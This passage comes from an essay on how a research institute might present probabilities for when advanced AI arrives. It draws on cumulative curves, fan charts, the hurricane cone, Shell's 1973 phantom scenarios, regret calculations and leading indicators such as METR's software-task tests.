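A reader can now see that the institute puts 60 percent of the probability outside the middle period. The line also shows that 2035 isn't the institute's median. The cumulative probability is 30 percent at the end of 2031, and adding half of the middle period's 40 percent brings it to 50. If that 40 percent is spread evenly, the median is the middle of 2037. The institute should state this date too, since few readers will work it out.

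How much the line corrects readers depends on what they would otherwise have assumed. A reader who gave each branch a third would already have been close to the institute's 30, 40 and 30 percent, but one who ignored the outer branches would have been badly wrong. If the institute's probabilities were 10, 80 and 10 percent, the reader who ignored the outer branches would have been closer than the one who gave each branch a third.

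Probabilities are especially useful for a dramatic outer branch. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program describes a scenario that the consulting firm Global Business Network wrote in 2003 for a small planning office at the Pentagon. In it, the climate cools abruptly, and shortages of food, water and energy produce 400 million migrants by 2020. The consultants presented it as a plausible worst case but didn't say how likely it was. Weeks after its publication in 2004, the Observer, a London newspaper, claimed to have obtained the study secretly and used it to criticise American climate policy. Other newspapers suggested that officials had suppressed it. The Pentagon office could only reply that the scenario was a consultant's speculation. A stated probability might not have stopped the coverage, but it would have given journalists and officials a figure to quote.

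Readers can take a published probability too seriously as well. The institute could reduce this risk by stating how far its numbers have moved recently or might move. Todd warns in one sentence that his own probabilities can easily shift by 25 points overnight, so readers know not to rely on the difference between 30 and 40 percent.

### Curves, fan charts and the hurricane cone

Authors can also replace the branches with a full probability distribution, such as a cumulative curve showing the chance that AI will have arrived by each year. Schneider prefers cumulative curves because readers can easily find any percentile on them. The one he uses for climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled, gives a 10 percent chance of 1.1°C or less, a 50 percent chance of 2°C or less, and a 10 percent chance of 6.8°C or more. A reader who remembered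 only the 2°C median would miss the one in ten chance of warming about as large as the difference between an ice age and a warm period.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave enough numbers to sketch a similar curve for AI. Adjusted for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100, the panel's forecasts give AGI roughly a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2039, 40 percent by 2050, 60 percent by 2065 and 80 percent by 2100. The remaining 20 percent covers arrival after 2100 or never, which a three-branch set with a date for each branch leaves out. A ministry for which being late is four times as bad as being early doesn't need the median to set its deadline. It should be ready by the date with a 20 percent chance, which is 2039 on this curve.

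A fan chart shows how a quantity may change over time, with a central line inside shaded bands that widen into the future. An author could plot a measure of AI's ability this way, so readers can see when the line and each band reach the required level. But the central line is a new middle for readers to follow, and they may ignore the shading.

The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone around the expected path of a storm's centre, and in 2004 its maps usually also had a line down the middle. Many people in Florida read that line as the forecast when Hurricane Charley approached. The line ran towards Tampa Bay, but the storm turned and came ashore well to the south, near Punta Gorda. That stretch of coast was inside the cone, but the landfall still surprised many residents who had been watching the line.

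The cone is easy to misread in other ways too. It widens because forecasters are less certain about later days, but readers can take this to mean that the storm itself will grow. It covers only the likely path of the storm's centre, so people outside it may wrongly feel safe. Removing the centre line would take away the most obvious thing to follow, but readers could still imagine a line through the middle.

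The Bank of England began publishing fan charts for inflation in the 1990s. In April 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and recommended that it drop the charts and publish alternative scenarios alongside its central forecast. He found that the charts conveyed little that the Bank couldn't convey more directly, and that they got little public attention. In November 2024 the Bank described three cases for how long inflationary pressure would persist and said that its main projection was based on the middle one, so readers who took that case as the forecast were right.

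A good chart can't correct a distribution that is too narrow. Wack reproduces a respected oil company's 1978 forecast range for world demand, and by 1984 demand was far outside it. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's estimate of the speed-up in AI progress similarly fell far out in the tail of its own August forecast. Authors who publish a curve should therefore publish their earlier curves too, so readers can see how often events have fallen in the tails.

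### One main scenario and two delays

Shell used a central scenario differently in 1973. Its planners had become certain that oil supplies would be disrupted, so they dropped the scenarios with enough oil and made the disruption their surprise-free case. They then added two "phantom" scenarios, which delayed the disruption by 5 and 15 years. They considered both illusions, but included them because the economy was booming and many managers were reluctant to stop expanding refineries and building tankers.

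Shell based the two delays on its investments, not on a forecast. The five-year delay was the typical time it took to bring a new oil facility into service, and the 15-year delay was the time it took to pay off the facility's cost. Managers could use the phantoms to measure the regret of preparing for a disruption that didn't come for years. In decision theory, a plan's regret is its cost minus the cost of the plan that would have been best in hindsight.

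To adapt this to AI, the institute could write one main scenario in which AI arrives in 2029, and the ministry could choose which delays to test. If inspectors take three years to train and their equipment lasts ten, the ministry would test arrival in 2032 and 2039. Maintaining the safeguards costs £1 million a year, so being ready by 2029 has a regret of £3 million if AI arrives in 2032 and £10 million if it arrives in 2039. Waiting has a regret of £L million if AI arrives in 2029. An official who wants to minimise her largest possible regret should be ready by 2029 whenever L is more than 10. She needs to take all three dates seriously but doesn't need a probability for any of them.

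A reader would still see three dates, with 2032 in the middle, but 2032 would have no story of its own, and the ministry would label it as a test of what a three-year delay would cost. That would make it harder to mistake for the forecast than a branch with its own title and narrative. Readers could instead easily take the main scenario as a prediction of 2029.

This was less of a problem for Shell, because its planners expected the main scenario. They could think of only two developments that would delay the disruption, and they ruled out both. One was the discovery of oil reserves as large as the Middle East's in a region that could easily spend the revenue. The other was consuming countries taking control of the producers by political or military means.

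Nobody can rule out delays to AI in the same way. A shortage of chips or energy, disappointing research or a deliberate slowdown could each postpone it by years. An institute that gave 2029 a 30 percent chance and called its later dates phantoms would be telling readers to ignore 70 percent of its forecast. It could still use the delays to measure regret, but it should describe them as real possibilities and print their probabilities.

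Shell's phantoms also tested only delays. The planners' 1972 scenarios put the disruption in 1975, but it came in autumn 1973. If the institute made 2035 its main date and added delays of 5 and 15 years, the ministry would never test its plans against a 2029 arrival, which could do it the most harm. The main scenario in this design should therefore be an early one, even if the institute's median is later.

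The planners did vary the oil shock's timing relative to the business cycle, simulating it before, during and after a downturn. This led Shell to prepare for a more serious economic decline than it would otherwise have expected. The ministry could likewise suppose that AI arrives just before an election, during a recession or shortly after a change of government. These cases test the same plan under different conditions, and none of them looks like a moderate date.

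Wack thought the 1973 scenarios worked far better than earlier ones, but he can't separate the effect of the phantom scenarios from that of events. He says the oil embargo that October soon convinced any managers who still had doubts. A similar arrangement had achieved less the year before. Shell had asked its main operating companies to test their strategies against two scenarios of disruption and to use a third, in which the world muddled through, only as a check.

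### Signs of an early or a late arrival

The institute can also list events for readers to watch for. Wack gives the example of heavy monsoon rain in the upper basin of the Ganges. Its effects reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days after that, and Benares two days later. An official in Benares who hears about the rain knows roughly when its effects will arrive there.

No one has timed the arrival of advanced AI before, so signs of it can only change the probabilities. In METR's tests, for example, public models could complete 27-hour software tasks as of November 2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. AI would complete tasks of that length around September 2027 at the faster doubling rate METR reported in November 2026, or in the middle of 2028 at the older rate. The institute could therefore ask whether AI completes month-long software tasks by the end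 of 2027, which falls between those dates.

Suppose it expects to see this sign with a probability of 90 percent if the 2029 branch is right, 50 percent if the 2035 branch is right and 10 percent if the 2050 branch is right. Multiplying these by the branches' original probabilities gives 27, 20 and 3 percent, which add up to 50. Dividing each product by that total gives the branches' new probabilities if the sign appears, and a similar calculation gives their probabilities if it doesn't.

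| | 2029 branch | 2035 branch | 2050 branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the end of 2027 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| If the sign appears | 54% | 40% | 6% |
| If it does not appear | 6% | 40% | 54% |

The median moves to 2029 if the sign appears and to 2050 if it doesn't, but the probability of the 2035 branch stays at 40 percent either way, so a reader who followed only that branch would think nothing had happened. Yet the sign could reverse the ministry's plan. If it appears, being ready by 2029 is cheaper than being ready by 2035 as long as the loss exceeds about 5 years of maintenance. If it doesn't appear, that threshold rises to about 94 years.

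A sign helps only if it appears early enough. Inspectors who take three years to train can't be ready by 2029 if the ministry waits until the end of 2027 to start. The ministry would do better to begin training now, then use the sign to decide whether to buy the expensive equipment. Lempert and colleagues describe a similar climate plan, which sets an initial rate of emissions cuts and uses indicators to decide when to change it.

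The sign also needs to be relevant to the outcome. Software is easier to check automatically than most office work, so AI might handle month-long programming jobs years before it can replace a negotiator or a manager. The institute could add a second sign from another field, such as whether insurers let AI settle complex claims without human review. It shouldn't treat the two signs as independent evidence if the same improvement in AI would cause both.

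Testers also change their tests. METR moved to harder tasks in 2026 and reports that AI's abilities are becoming more difficult to measure, so by the end of 2027 a reader may be unable to compare the result with the original 27 hours. When the institute publishes the branches, it should name the test, the level and the deadline, and say what it will use instead if METR retires the test. Otherwise people who prefer 2035 can argue that any result supports their date.
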